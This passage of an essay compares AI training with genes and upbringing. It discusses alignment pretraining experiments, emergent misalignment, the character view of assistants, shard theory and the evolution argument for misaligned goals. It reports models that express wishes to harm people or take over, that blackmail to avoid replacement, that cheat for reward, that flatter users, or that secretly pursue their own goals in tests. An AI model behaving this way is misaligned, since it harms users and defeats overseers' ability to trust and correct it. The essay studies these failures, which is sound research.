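where *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. A standard algorithm that looks for the two most natural groups also scored 0.104.

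The base model therefore matters more than the dataset, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, models built on different base models were about 12% further apart than models built on the same one, compared with 4% for datasets. Chance also had a large effect on some biases. In the three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2, the scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, while scores on the MMLU knowledge test barely differed.

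Before fine-tuning, neither base model had much belief bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Fine-tuning made the bias pronounced, and the base model determined its direction. If this is a disposition, nobody could have detected it by testing the base models alone.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining text and design. A study of children adopted late has a similar problem, because their birth parents gave them both their genes and their early upbringing. Itzhak and colleagues partly dealt with the design differences by examining six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike in design. These models also grouped by base model.

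The method of fine-tuning probably also increased the base model's influence on the results. The researchers used LoRA instead of changing all the weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5, made with full fine-tuning, had a belief bias of 0.50, five times that of the LoRA version. Neither dataset was designed to change these biases, so the experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place. Fine-tuning aimed at them may leave much less.

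### Pretraining on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text and kept the architecture the same, to test whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when its prompt identifies it as an AI. The internet contains many stories about malevolent machines, along with technical articles about how AI might go wrong. Alex Turner had warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025) that a model trained to predict such text might adopt the bad goals it describes.

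The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed nearly all the documents about AI, about 9% of the total. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's invented documents and badly in the other's.

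They then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. The researchers had drawn 2,671 of the questions from articles about AI safety and written the invented documents around the same scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on these questions. The last column shows the results when the models also had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

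| Pretraining text | Base model | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is thus a difference between two base models. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap shrank from 36 points to 22, or to 25 with the instruction, which is still a large effect after so much further training. The effect also appeared on 1,503 questions from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no documents. The base models' rates on those questions were 40% with ordinary text and 6% with added text about aligned AI.

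But the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI went from worst of the four before fine-tuning to second best afterwards, which is a problem for the idea that pretraining creates a lasting disposition. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

Timing also mattered. Documents added late in pretraining seem to have had at least as much effect as those added early, which a theory of early experience would not predict. When the researchers added the bad documents only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and 43% of the time after fine-tuning with the instruction. Good documents worked almost as well when added only at the end as when added throughout, even though the model saw about a tenth as many tokens of them. After fine-tuning, without the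 instruction, the model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time with the late documents and 13% with documents throughout. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Accounts of this research differ on what happened when the fine-tuned models were trained further. In the December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, the further training used about 120 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The model pretrained on ordinary text drifted back to the misalignment rate of its base model, as if fine-tuning had only hidden its earlier behaviour. For the February 2026 version, Tice and colleagues repeated the test with 728 million tokens, and the models' misalignment rates stayed roughly where fine-tuning had left them. In a note added to the draft, the researchers concluded that they had been "mostly reading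 tea leaves". The draft also used a different set of documents and gave the main result as a fall from 41% to 4%, which is why two pairs of figures are in circulation.

### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a stronger effect of early training with a different kind of text. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model write short comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the document in the first person and cites the principles that apply. Some models got these comments throughout pretraining and others got the same comments only in the last stage, and then all had identical fine-tuning.

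At 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, the models that got the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Across such cases, the early models gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the late models and those that had never seen the comments gave it to learning and creativity.

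The advantage of starting early grew with scale. On risky choices, it was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. One would expect this if values learned early shape much of what a model learns later. But for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

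These results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from a late start. The tests may explain the difference. Most of Tice and colleagues' questions closely matched their documents, and a model can perhaps learn the right answer to a familiar kind of question at any time. The dilemmas were further from anything in the comments, so the model had to apply the principles to new cases.

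Even the effect of the early comments depended on later fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues normally fine-tuned their models on answers written in the same reflective voice as the comments. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, much of the benefit disappeared. Early training had made the models capable of behaving like a certain kind of assistant, and fine-tuning determined how much they did so. The two stages interacted, as genes and environment did in the *Achillea* plants.

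### How far the effect reaches

Choosing between two written options is very different from doing a job. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a base model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one version on 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then fine-tuned each version on examples and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. It left out safety training because that could have hidden the documents' effect.

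On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. The differences mostly disappeared in seven sets of chat-based tests. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The version trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a sixth, which measures concern for people's long-term well-being, and worse on the seventh, in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether a model will cheat, the three averages did not differ significantly.

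Both versions trained on documents did at least as well on every chat test as the version without them. OpenAI's researchers suspect that the documents helped by drawing attention to alignment, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. That would fit Tice and colleagues' surprising finding that a model trained on bad examples improved.

This is fairly strong evidence that adding a modest number of such stories late in pretraining does little to improve a model's conduct at work. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because OpenAI tried one kind of document at one point in training, and its researchers suggest that the effect might last longer if the documents were introduced earlier.

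AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had already argued that pretraining is "a minority influence" on alignment. The group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and some readers worried that future models would learn from it. The group replied that Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. It also pointed out that Claude seems to share its maker's interest in animal welfare, an interest that most people who write on the internet don't share.

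Its best evidence was a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model on fake articles stating that Claude often cheats to get a high score. The model then cheated more, but most kinds of later fine-tuning on its behaviour largely removed the tendency. The group also expected reinforcement learning to grow to about half of all training compute in 2026, and guessed that its influence on values would grow too.

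Tice and colleagues' later results suggest that "minority influence" is too strong as a general rule, since a gap of more than 20 points remained after millions of fine-tuning examples. But Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. When OpenAI did, the gap nearly vanished on questions other than the original ones, as AI Futures Project would have predicted. AI Futures Project also expected training on hard problems to make models ambitious for success and power, but in OpenAI's runs, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on.

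### Narrow training with broad effects

A little fine-tuning can also change a model far more than its developers intended. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses several examples. In the best-known one, from Betley and colleagues (2025), a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

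Tice and colleagues tested whether good early training gives a model a disposition robust enough to withstand harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining texts gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

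The same model kept its good behaviour through training on hundreds of millions of tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, but lost it after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice. The content of the later training might explain the difference, since the amount cannot. Writing Python doesn't involve treating anyone badly, whereas giving dangerous medical advice does.

A reader of AI Futures Project's essay suggested that fine-tuning might select a trait while the pretraining text determines which other traits come with it. The essay attributed sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, to people who rated friendly answers higher during fine-tuning. The reader accepted this, but thought that pretraining supplied the other traits that tend to go with flattery. In literature, an extreme flatterer is often a false friend who encourages someone's delusions.

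### What reinforcement learning has to work with

Reinforcement learning depends more directly on the base model because it can only reward what the model does. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of earning any reward in 100 training attempts. With a 5% success rate, the chance is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Karpathy ran into this cold start problem with untrained web agents.

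Existing habits also affect which of several good methods wins. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one adjustable number controls how often the model uses each method, and the average push on that number is

push = probability of the method × (its reward − average reward)

A model might use algebra in 20% of its attempts and a diagram in 2%. Both methods always work and earn a reward of 1, while every other attempt fails and earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.22. The push towards each method is its share of attempts times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156 for algebra and 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.0156 for diagrams. The two methods are equally good, but training strengthens algebra ten times as fast because the model already used it ten times as often.

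The text used at the end of pretraining can affect how well fine-tuned behavior survives further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that differed only in this text. The researchers fine-tuned each model to refuse certain requests, then gave them all the same further training, either on preferences or by reinforcement learning. The further training weakened the models' tendency to refuse by different amounts, depending on the earlier text.

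Fine-tuning is not necessarily limited to bringing out what a base model already does. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn codes and ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Programs such as AlphaZero have also learned chess and Go from random weights. Because they play against themselves, they win often enough to learn even as beginners. Without self-play or something similar, a model learns most easily by building on habits it already has.

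### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer one explanation for both why the effects of pretraining persist and why the sudden changes happen. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say next, so it learns to imitate them, including heroes, swindlers and robots. Fine-tuning selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and the model then writes what that character would say. Several writers had proposed this idea before, and Marks and colleagues do not claim to have invented it.

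One can treat each fine-tuning example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Bayes's rule then gives the new odds between two characters:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier one character is to produce the example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than careful, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a careful one to put a security hole in someone's code unasked. Training on one example of such code raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%. A second example raises the probability to 96%. Gradient descent does not literally do this calculation, and real fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, but the calculation shows how narrow training could change how a model behaves in general.

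It also suggests why stories about good AI failed to protect Tice and colleagues' models. The stories changed the characters' starting odds but didn't eliminate any of them. If pretraining had made the malicious character ten times rarer, two examples would still raise its probability to 72%, and a third would raise it to 99%.

The best evidence for this view is that a small change to the request can prevent emergent misalignment. If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code but does not become malicious more generally. A careful programmer would also write insecure code when asked, so the examples do not make a malicious character more likely. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying by playing a bully in a school play.

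Measurements inside models also suggest that fine-tuning draws on what pretraining established. In a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others, and found it in the base models too. Marks and colleagues admit that researchers may find patterns from pretraining easier to interpret, and so may overlook those that fine-tuning creates.

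They also borrow an argument from biology. Evolution made wings, flippers and hands by modifying the bones of one ancestral forelimb, and they expect gradient descent to similarly adapt characters the model has already learned. This is yet another mapping between evolution and AI training, with pretraining as ancestry and fine-tuning as further evolution. But it assumes only that changing an existing structure is easier than building a new one, which is plausible for both processes.

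On this view, a base model has a range of characters, some easier to bring out than others, rather than a single disposition for fine-tuning to adjust. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves many of their habits unchanged, as Itzhak and colleagues found with cognitive biases. But a narrow dataset that strongly implies a different character can replace much of the Assistant's behaviour at once.

### What would count against the character view

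An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of this view, that a fine-tuned model still only predicts text, with better information about the Assistant. The prompt was a user's message that said a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model got. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

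The base model usually gave the two results of the coin flip about equal probability. After fine-tuning, the model favoured the result that suited the Assistant, even though it was writing someone else's part. Text prediction alone would not explain this change, because the result of a coin flip does not depend on which task it selects. Still, Marks and colleagues do not think this settles how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

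Other awkward cases for the theory are mistakes that no person would make, such as when a model that can solve advanced mathematics states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model trying to portray a competent character but lacking the ability. That may be true each time, but if every inhuman act counts as a poor performance, no behaviour could contradict the theory.

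A fairer test of the character view would vary which traits go together in the pretraining text. Developers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text in which people who write insecure code are unusually kind, then fine-tune both to write insecure code. The view predicts that only the model pretrained on ordinary text will turn malicious. If both did, the association between insecure code and malice would have to come from somewhere other than the characters in the text. Tice and colleagues instead varied how well AIs behaved, so their failure to prevent emergent misalignment does not settle whether the view is right. OpenAI's results count somewhat against it, because on that view, documents about how AIs behave should have changed the Assistant in chats and agentic work as well as on matching questions.

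Long reinforcement learning could also produce behaviour that belongs to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users talking, which might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. Each reply would sound like an ordinary person, and none of the characters would want to prolong the conversation, but the switching would prolong it. Someone who understood every character perfectly still couldn't predict when the model would switch.

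## Inherited drives and the origin of goals

A language model can write as a hungry or frightened character because its training text describes such people. A newborn animal inherits hunger and other drives, as well as a capacity to learn, and what it wants as an adult develops from both. The simulated chicks in Wood's laboratory could learn, but they probably lacked the drive that makes a real chick imprint.

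Whether an AI system can have drives without genes for them depends on what drives do in an animal and whether anything in training does the same job.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, according to how each comes to work. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90% of a human brain. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that its adjustable connections start out random and its outputs are useless to the animal until experience shapes them. Genes supply only its layout and learning rules. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build its circuits for particular jobs, such as swallowing. It also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

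On Byrnes's account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's run similar learning algorithms but develop different interests because they receive different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward winning respect. Adam Marblestone had made a similar proposal in 2016, suggesting that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in which Marblestone recalls that proposal, calls Byrnes's version a remarkable synthesis.

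The division also explains why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead because such a shape is often a hawk. The visual cortex may well learn to recognize these shapes, but nothing determines in advance which neurons will recognize them, so genes cannot connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. The reflex instead uses a simpler visual centre in the brainstem, where the wiring is predictable.

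Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, found support for the division in recent atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but repeat largely the same cell types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, with many small groups of cells that each have their own type. Experimenters have produced thirst, itch, nausea and even something like loneliness in rodents by stimulating particular groups in these regions. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by copying one module many times, whereas every innate drive needs its own hardware.

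The atlases are good evidence that genes specify the steering regions in more detail, but they do not show that the cortex starts out random, since inherited rules could wire even a few cell types in a useful pattern. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with the interpretation and thank him for help with the writing, so it is not independent support for his view. The chicks still expected hidden objects to stay put after days in a world where they didn't, so they seem to have had more than a random network and some rewards. Byrnes could attribute that expectation to the brainstem's own visual system, but then more of perception would be innate than "from scratch" suggests.

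### What steers an AI system

The closest counterpart to a steering subsystem in AI training is whatever turns events into a training signal. Chen and Macosko's example is AlphaZero, whose reward is +1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss. All its strategy follows from that rule. For a language model, the signal comes first from the prediction loss and later from a reward model or a program that checks answers.

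Other choices in the code seem to matter much less for goals. Pope expects that replacing one common optimizer with another would hardly affect how nice a language model turned out, and he describes architecture, unlike data, as "values neutral".

A reward model, like an innate drive, shapes learning from outside the learner. But an infant's drives operate from birth, while a language model has already learned most of what it knows before a reward model scores its first answer. Chen and Macosko suspect that AI systems are hard to align partly because developers add a single learned reward to a finished network, whereas animals have many drives that check one another. The suggestion is reasonable, but having many drives does not make an animal safe for others. Leopards have many drives and are still dangerous to people.

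Drives also operate throughout life. A person who skips lunch gets hungrier during the afternoon, whether or not they learn anything. Once developers freeze a model's weights, the reward model is no longer used, and only the habits it produced remain.

A reward model can respond to concepts that the brainstem and hypothalamus have no access to, such as debt or plagiarism. It is usually a language model, so it can give an answer a low score for being dishonest. But it scores only what the model being trained wrote, so two models that write the same honest answer for different reasons get the same score.

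Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AI's steering subsystem into three groups. Some drives, such as curiosity early in training, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others are human but optional, including hunger and the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and compassion. The third group is everything else a programmer might reward, such as an increase in a bank balance, which no animal evolved to find innately rewarding. Byrnes expects developers to choose mostly from the third group, because the obvious way to get a result is to reward it.

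An AI has no genes for hunger, but this rules out only a hunger that arises the way an animal's does. A reward for a growing bank balance could play the same part in training as a taste for sugar plays in childhood. An AI can also learn to seek something because it helps achieve another goal. In Byrnes's example, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprising information, much as a curious person would, even if it is no longer rewarded for curiosity.

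For the second group, Byrnes cites people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. They make elaborate plans and understand honour and fairness well enough to answer questions about them, but neither value motivates them. Byrnes argues partly from personal acquaintance, and such people do have some social instincts, but the example still makes it hard to believe that intelligence brings kindness. A language model's knowledge of ethics is similarly weak evidence about its motives, although pretraining on stories about well-behaved AIs did change what models chose in tests.

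### Whether genes can refer to a learned idea

If the cortex learns from scratch, genes have no obvious way to make anyone afraid of death. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes cannot specify this fear directly. A child forms the concept of death through experience, in some unpredictable set of neurons. To attach fear to the concept, a genetically specified circuit would have to detect when those neurons were active. But the genome is fixed before the concept forms, so it contains no information about where the concept will be.

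Turner compares this with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can write code that finds the concept in the network and counts the trees. The same difficulty would apply to circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner, or about who has higher status. But genes can use signals that arrive at predictable places. A circuit attached to the nerve cells of the retina could respond to cute faces and release a reward.

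Genes might be able to locate a learned concept if it formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. If genes relied on the usual location of the concept of a person, people born blind should lose whatever concern for others depended on it, and he assumes they don't. He at first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. He raised his probability for the broader claim that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought to about 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. These figures are his own judgments, not estimates from data.

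Turner accepts that genes shape the whole adult brain indirectly, so his argument rules out only genes directly detecting a learned concept. Readers suggested several indirect routes. Bodies had systems for regulating food, temperature and mating long before they had large brains. Genes could set goals in terms of signals from those systems, and the brain could then learn which things in the world affect them. Turner thought this sounded right but did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify. Another reader mentioned research on snakes and spiders. People may inherit a tendency to look at such shapes, which would give them more chances to learn to fear the animals.

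A third reply is based on imprinting. A simple innate detector only needs to pick out roughly the right target during an early period, while the brain is learning a much better concept of that target. The attachment then passes to the learned concept. The method fails when something else meets the detector's crude test during that period, because the animal becomes attached to that instead. Wood's chicks, for example, imprinted on a shape on a screen.

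These replies do not refute Turner's narrow claim, but they weaken the broader conclusion that genes have little influence over which ideas people come to care about. A crude detector, a well-timed period for learning and a predictable environment can together produce a fairly specific attachment.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on the genome argument. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it, a value is an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that particular situations activate. They call each such influence a shard. (CHAI is a research centre at Berkeley where Turner was then working.)

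In CHAI's example, a friend smiles and the smile triggers an innate reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After many such events, the person is inclined towards plans that involve friends whenever friends come to mind. Different shards favour different plans, and the competition between them determines what the person chooses.

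Reward strengthens whatever came before it, but a person need not come to want the reward itself. Someone who has grown fond of a friend wants the friend to be well, and would probably refuse to replace the friend with a device that produced the same brain signal. If AI training works the same way, a model trained with a reward will end up valuing things that accompanied the reward, and not necessarily the reward itself.

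This is also why the theory interested people who work on AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On that view, people are the only learners known to have acquired human values, and developers can control a model's rewards more than any parent can control a child's.

In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue that has come before a reward. But the theory does not deal with top-down influences, which may make learned values less dependent on the situation where they formed. For instance, a person who decides to become a vegetarian after reading a book may change what they eat at home, at work and on holiday all at once, without having been rewarded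 for it in any of those places.

### Miller's evidence from twins

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory is close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. He points out that every serious blank-slate theory has allowed for a few innate rewards. He thinks research on heredity contradicts shard theory, because nearly every human trait that researchers can measure reliably is partly heritable, including political, religious and moral attitudes.

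| What researchers measured | Average heritability |
|---|---|
| 17,804 human traits of all kinds, in over 14 million pairs of twins (2015) | 49% |
| The five main personality traits, in 134 studies (2015) | about 40% |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 20% |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 80% |
| Animal behaviour, from 476 estimates (2019) | 24% |

The 49% covers physical traits such as metabolism as well as behaviour, so it does not measure the heritability of values specifically. Miller adds that growing up in the same home typically had negligible effects, and that heritability often rises with age. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

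But heritability concerns differences between people, and a difference can be heritable even if no gene refers to the thing people differ about. Suppose people vary in how unpleasant they find surprises, purely because of their genes, and that this affects how much they come to like strict rules:

liking for strict rules = 0.7 × inherited dislike of surprises + 0.714 × personal experience

Suppose both quantities on the right have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. The variance of the attitude is then 0.7² + 0.714², or about 1. Identical twins share the first quantity, so their attitudes correlate at 0.49. Fraternal twins share half the genetic variation, so theirs correlate at 0.245. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of 49%, the same as the average in the table. But the genes in this invented case contain nothing about rules, and people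 learn any liking they have for rules.

Turner made the same point with mathematical ability, which is heritable although no ancestor needed algebra. Genes might affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how neurons first connect. A trait can also be innate but have low heritability. For example, genes build a hand with five fingers, but many differences in adults' finger counts come from accidents, so that number can have low heritability. A value that everyone shares could be innate and have no heritability, because heritability requires variation.

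Miller also cites brain scans that show genetic influence on connections throughout the cortex. This evidence counts against a literal reading of shard theory's assumption that the cortex starts out more or less random, but it does not show that any inherited connection represents a value.

The family results are harder for shard theory to explain. Parents control a large share of a young child's rewards, so if values form from rewarded experience, a shared upbringing should make siblings more alike. The invented equation avoided this prediction only by assuming that twins' experiences were unrelated. Perhaps they nearly are, in the ways that matter, since children in one home have different friends and respond differently to the same parent. Inherited rewards also affect which experiences people seek out. A child who enjoys company makes more friends and so gets more practice at enjoying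 it, which could make heritability rise with age. These explanations are plausible, but Turner and Pope did not predict the results from their theory.

Miller also objects that genes never needed to scan a finished heart or spine to build one. Variants that built better hearts spread, and information passed only from genes to bodies. This is true, but it doesn't answer Turner. A heart forms in the same place in every embryo, so a gene can act on the cells there, whereas the concept of death has no such fixed place.

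The dispute is partly about how simple the innate rewards are. Byrnes, replying to Miller, estimated that describing the reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Even thousands of lines would cover far more than a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. The cell atlases support Miller on the complexity of the rewards, since they show thousands of distinct types of neuron, most of them in the regions that hold the drives. The concentration of types in those regions also supports Byrnes and Turner on where the detail is.

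### The argument from evolution

A well-known argument that AI systems will have the wrong goals is also based on natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* summarizes their reasoning, evolution shaped people purely for reproduction, yet people don't mind using condoms, so there is little reason to expect better from training language models.

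Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes only for how well they reproduced.
2. The people it produced do not aim at reproducing their genes. They want sex, sweet food and friends, and will use contraception or artificial sweeteners.
3. Gradient descent is similar in the way that matters. It favours whatever produces good results in training, and many different motives could do that.
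4. A trained AI will therefore probably want something other than what its developers intended, and they will not be able to predict what.
5. When the AI becomes powerful enough to have many new options, the difference will be disastrous for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the fourth step with aliens who study early humans. The aliens might work out that people would crave sugar, fat and salt. They would not predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt fits those cravings at least as well.

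Yudkowsky had tried to explain the second step years earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*. A creature that cared only about its genes would have to work out which actions spread them, but no animal understood natural selection until less than two centuries ago. So selection could only supply motives that worked in animals that did not understand their purpose. This reason doesn't carry over well to language models, which have read a great deal about what developers want before anyone rewards them for it. Still, it is possible to understand a purpose without sharing it, as Byrnes's sociopaths illustrate.

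In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the uncontroversial fact that people don't maximize their genes from the stronger claim that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The argument is for the stronger claim, which depends on the third step, and most objections are to that step.

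### Objections and replies

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness was never a goal for people to miss. It also disputes the usual story that evolution gave people a desire for sex, and that children followed from it until contraception separated the two. People plainly want children as well, and many go to great trouble to have them. One reader accepted most of the biology and conceded that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for AI systems that acquire unintended goals. That seems fair, because the argument requires only a large gap between what a process favours and what its products want.

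Pope objects that the example does not show a trained system changing its behaviour in new surroundings. No one grew up on the ancestral African savannah and then moved to a city with ice cream shops. Each person learns from birth, so ancient and modern people are "different training runs" with different data. A modern child who eats ice cream gets a reward from an innate circuit and comes to like ice cream, as one would expect from training on it.

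Pope also compares how closely evolution and AI developers supervise a learner. A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes more than 1.2 billion updates before selection makes one small change to the population's genes. Evolution does not intervene when a young person starts learning something that will reduce their number of descendants, whereas developers see results throughout training and can step in. According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), evolution shaped people's learning process indirectly, while developers train the system itself. Pope claims that childhood is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though not that it is a very good one.

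Defenders of the analogy answer that the extra layer is a minor detail. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences change the lesson. The optimist cites the many cases in which engineers trained a network to do something and the network learned to do it. Those cases are real, but they mostly show how networks behave on inputs like those in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an AI will do when it has options it never had before.

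A better reply looks for the same gap within one lifetime. Someone whose family sat round the fire together on wet days may love rain as an adult, long after the family has gone. The rain only came with the reward, but this kind of learning attaches value to whatever accompanies a reward, and it does not require evolution.

Ice cream is a different sort of failure. There are two gaps between natural selection and an adult's wants. The first is between reproduction and the innate rewards. Miller's later essay *Biomimetic alignment* treats such rewards as evolved guesses about what helps an animal survive, not as facts that the environment supplies. Sweetness was a good guess when sweet things were mostly fruit. The second gap is between the rewards and what a person learns to value, as with the rain. Developers can likewise reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and get a model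 that values something that merely accompanied it.

In a well-known AI example, developers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups without finishing the race. Chen and Macosko compare this to caribou, which migrate according to day length even though a warming climate has shifted the growth of the plants they eat. In both cases, the signal had once seemed a good substitute for what the developers wanted or what helped the animals' genes spread.

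Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and training but still expects problems, and retells the story of human evolution with a deliberate designer in place of natural selection. The designer wants people to survive and have descendants, so she gives them pain, hunger, a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. She tests the design on the savannah, then leaves people alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, they are following astrology, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. She would not have predicted this, even though she designed every drive herself.

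In this version, the designer corresponds to the programmer and a human life to a training run, which is the mapping Pope prefers. The conclusion that goals are hard to foresee still holds. But the designer stops watching, so the story applies best to AI systems that keep learning and inventing things for a long time without supervision.

Selective breeding suggests that even the comparison with evolution does not have to lead to step four. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined people breeding an intelligent animal for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly animals continuing to run the programme carefully. He thought this would plausibly work until the animals were far more capable than people are now. Dogs are some evidence for this, since breeders wanted animals that got on with people and largely succeeded. Breeders also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to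 breathe, because they selected for looks without checking enough other traits.

The steps therefore depend on the mapping to different degrees:

| Claim | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Good results in training can come from several different motives | Holds | Holds |
| The learner will not want the thing that training favours | Holds for genetic fitness | Often false, since people do come to want what rewards them |
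| Nobody corrects a learner that is going wrong | Holds, except in breeding | False while developers keep testing and retraining |
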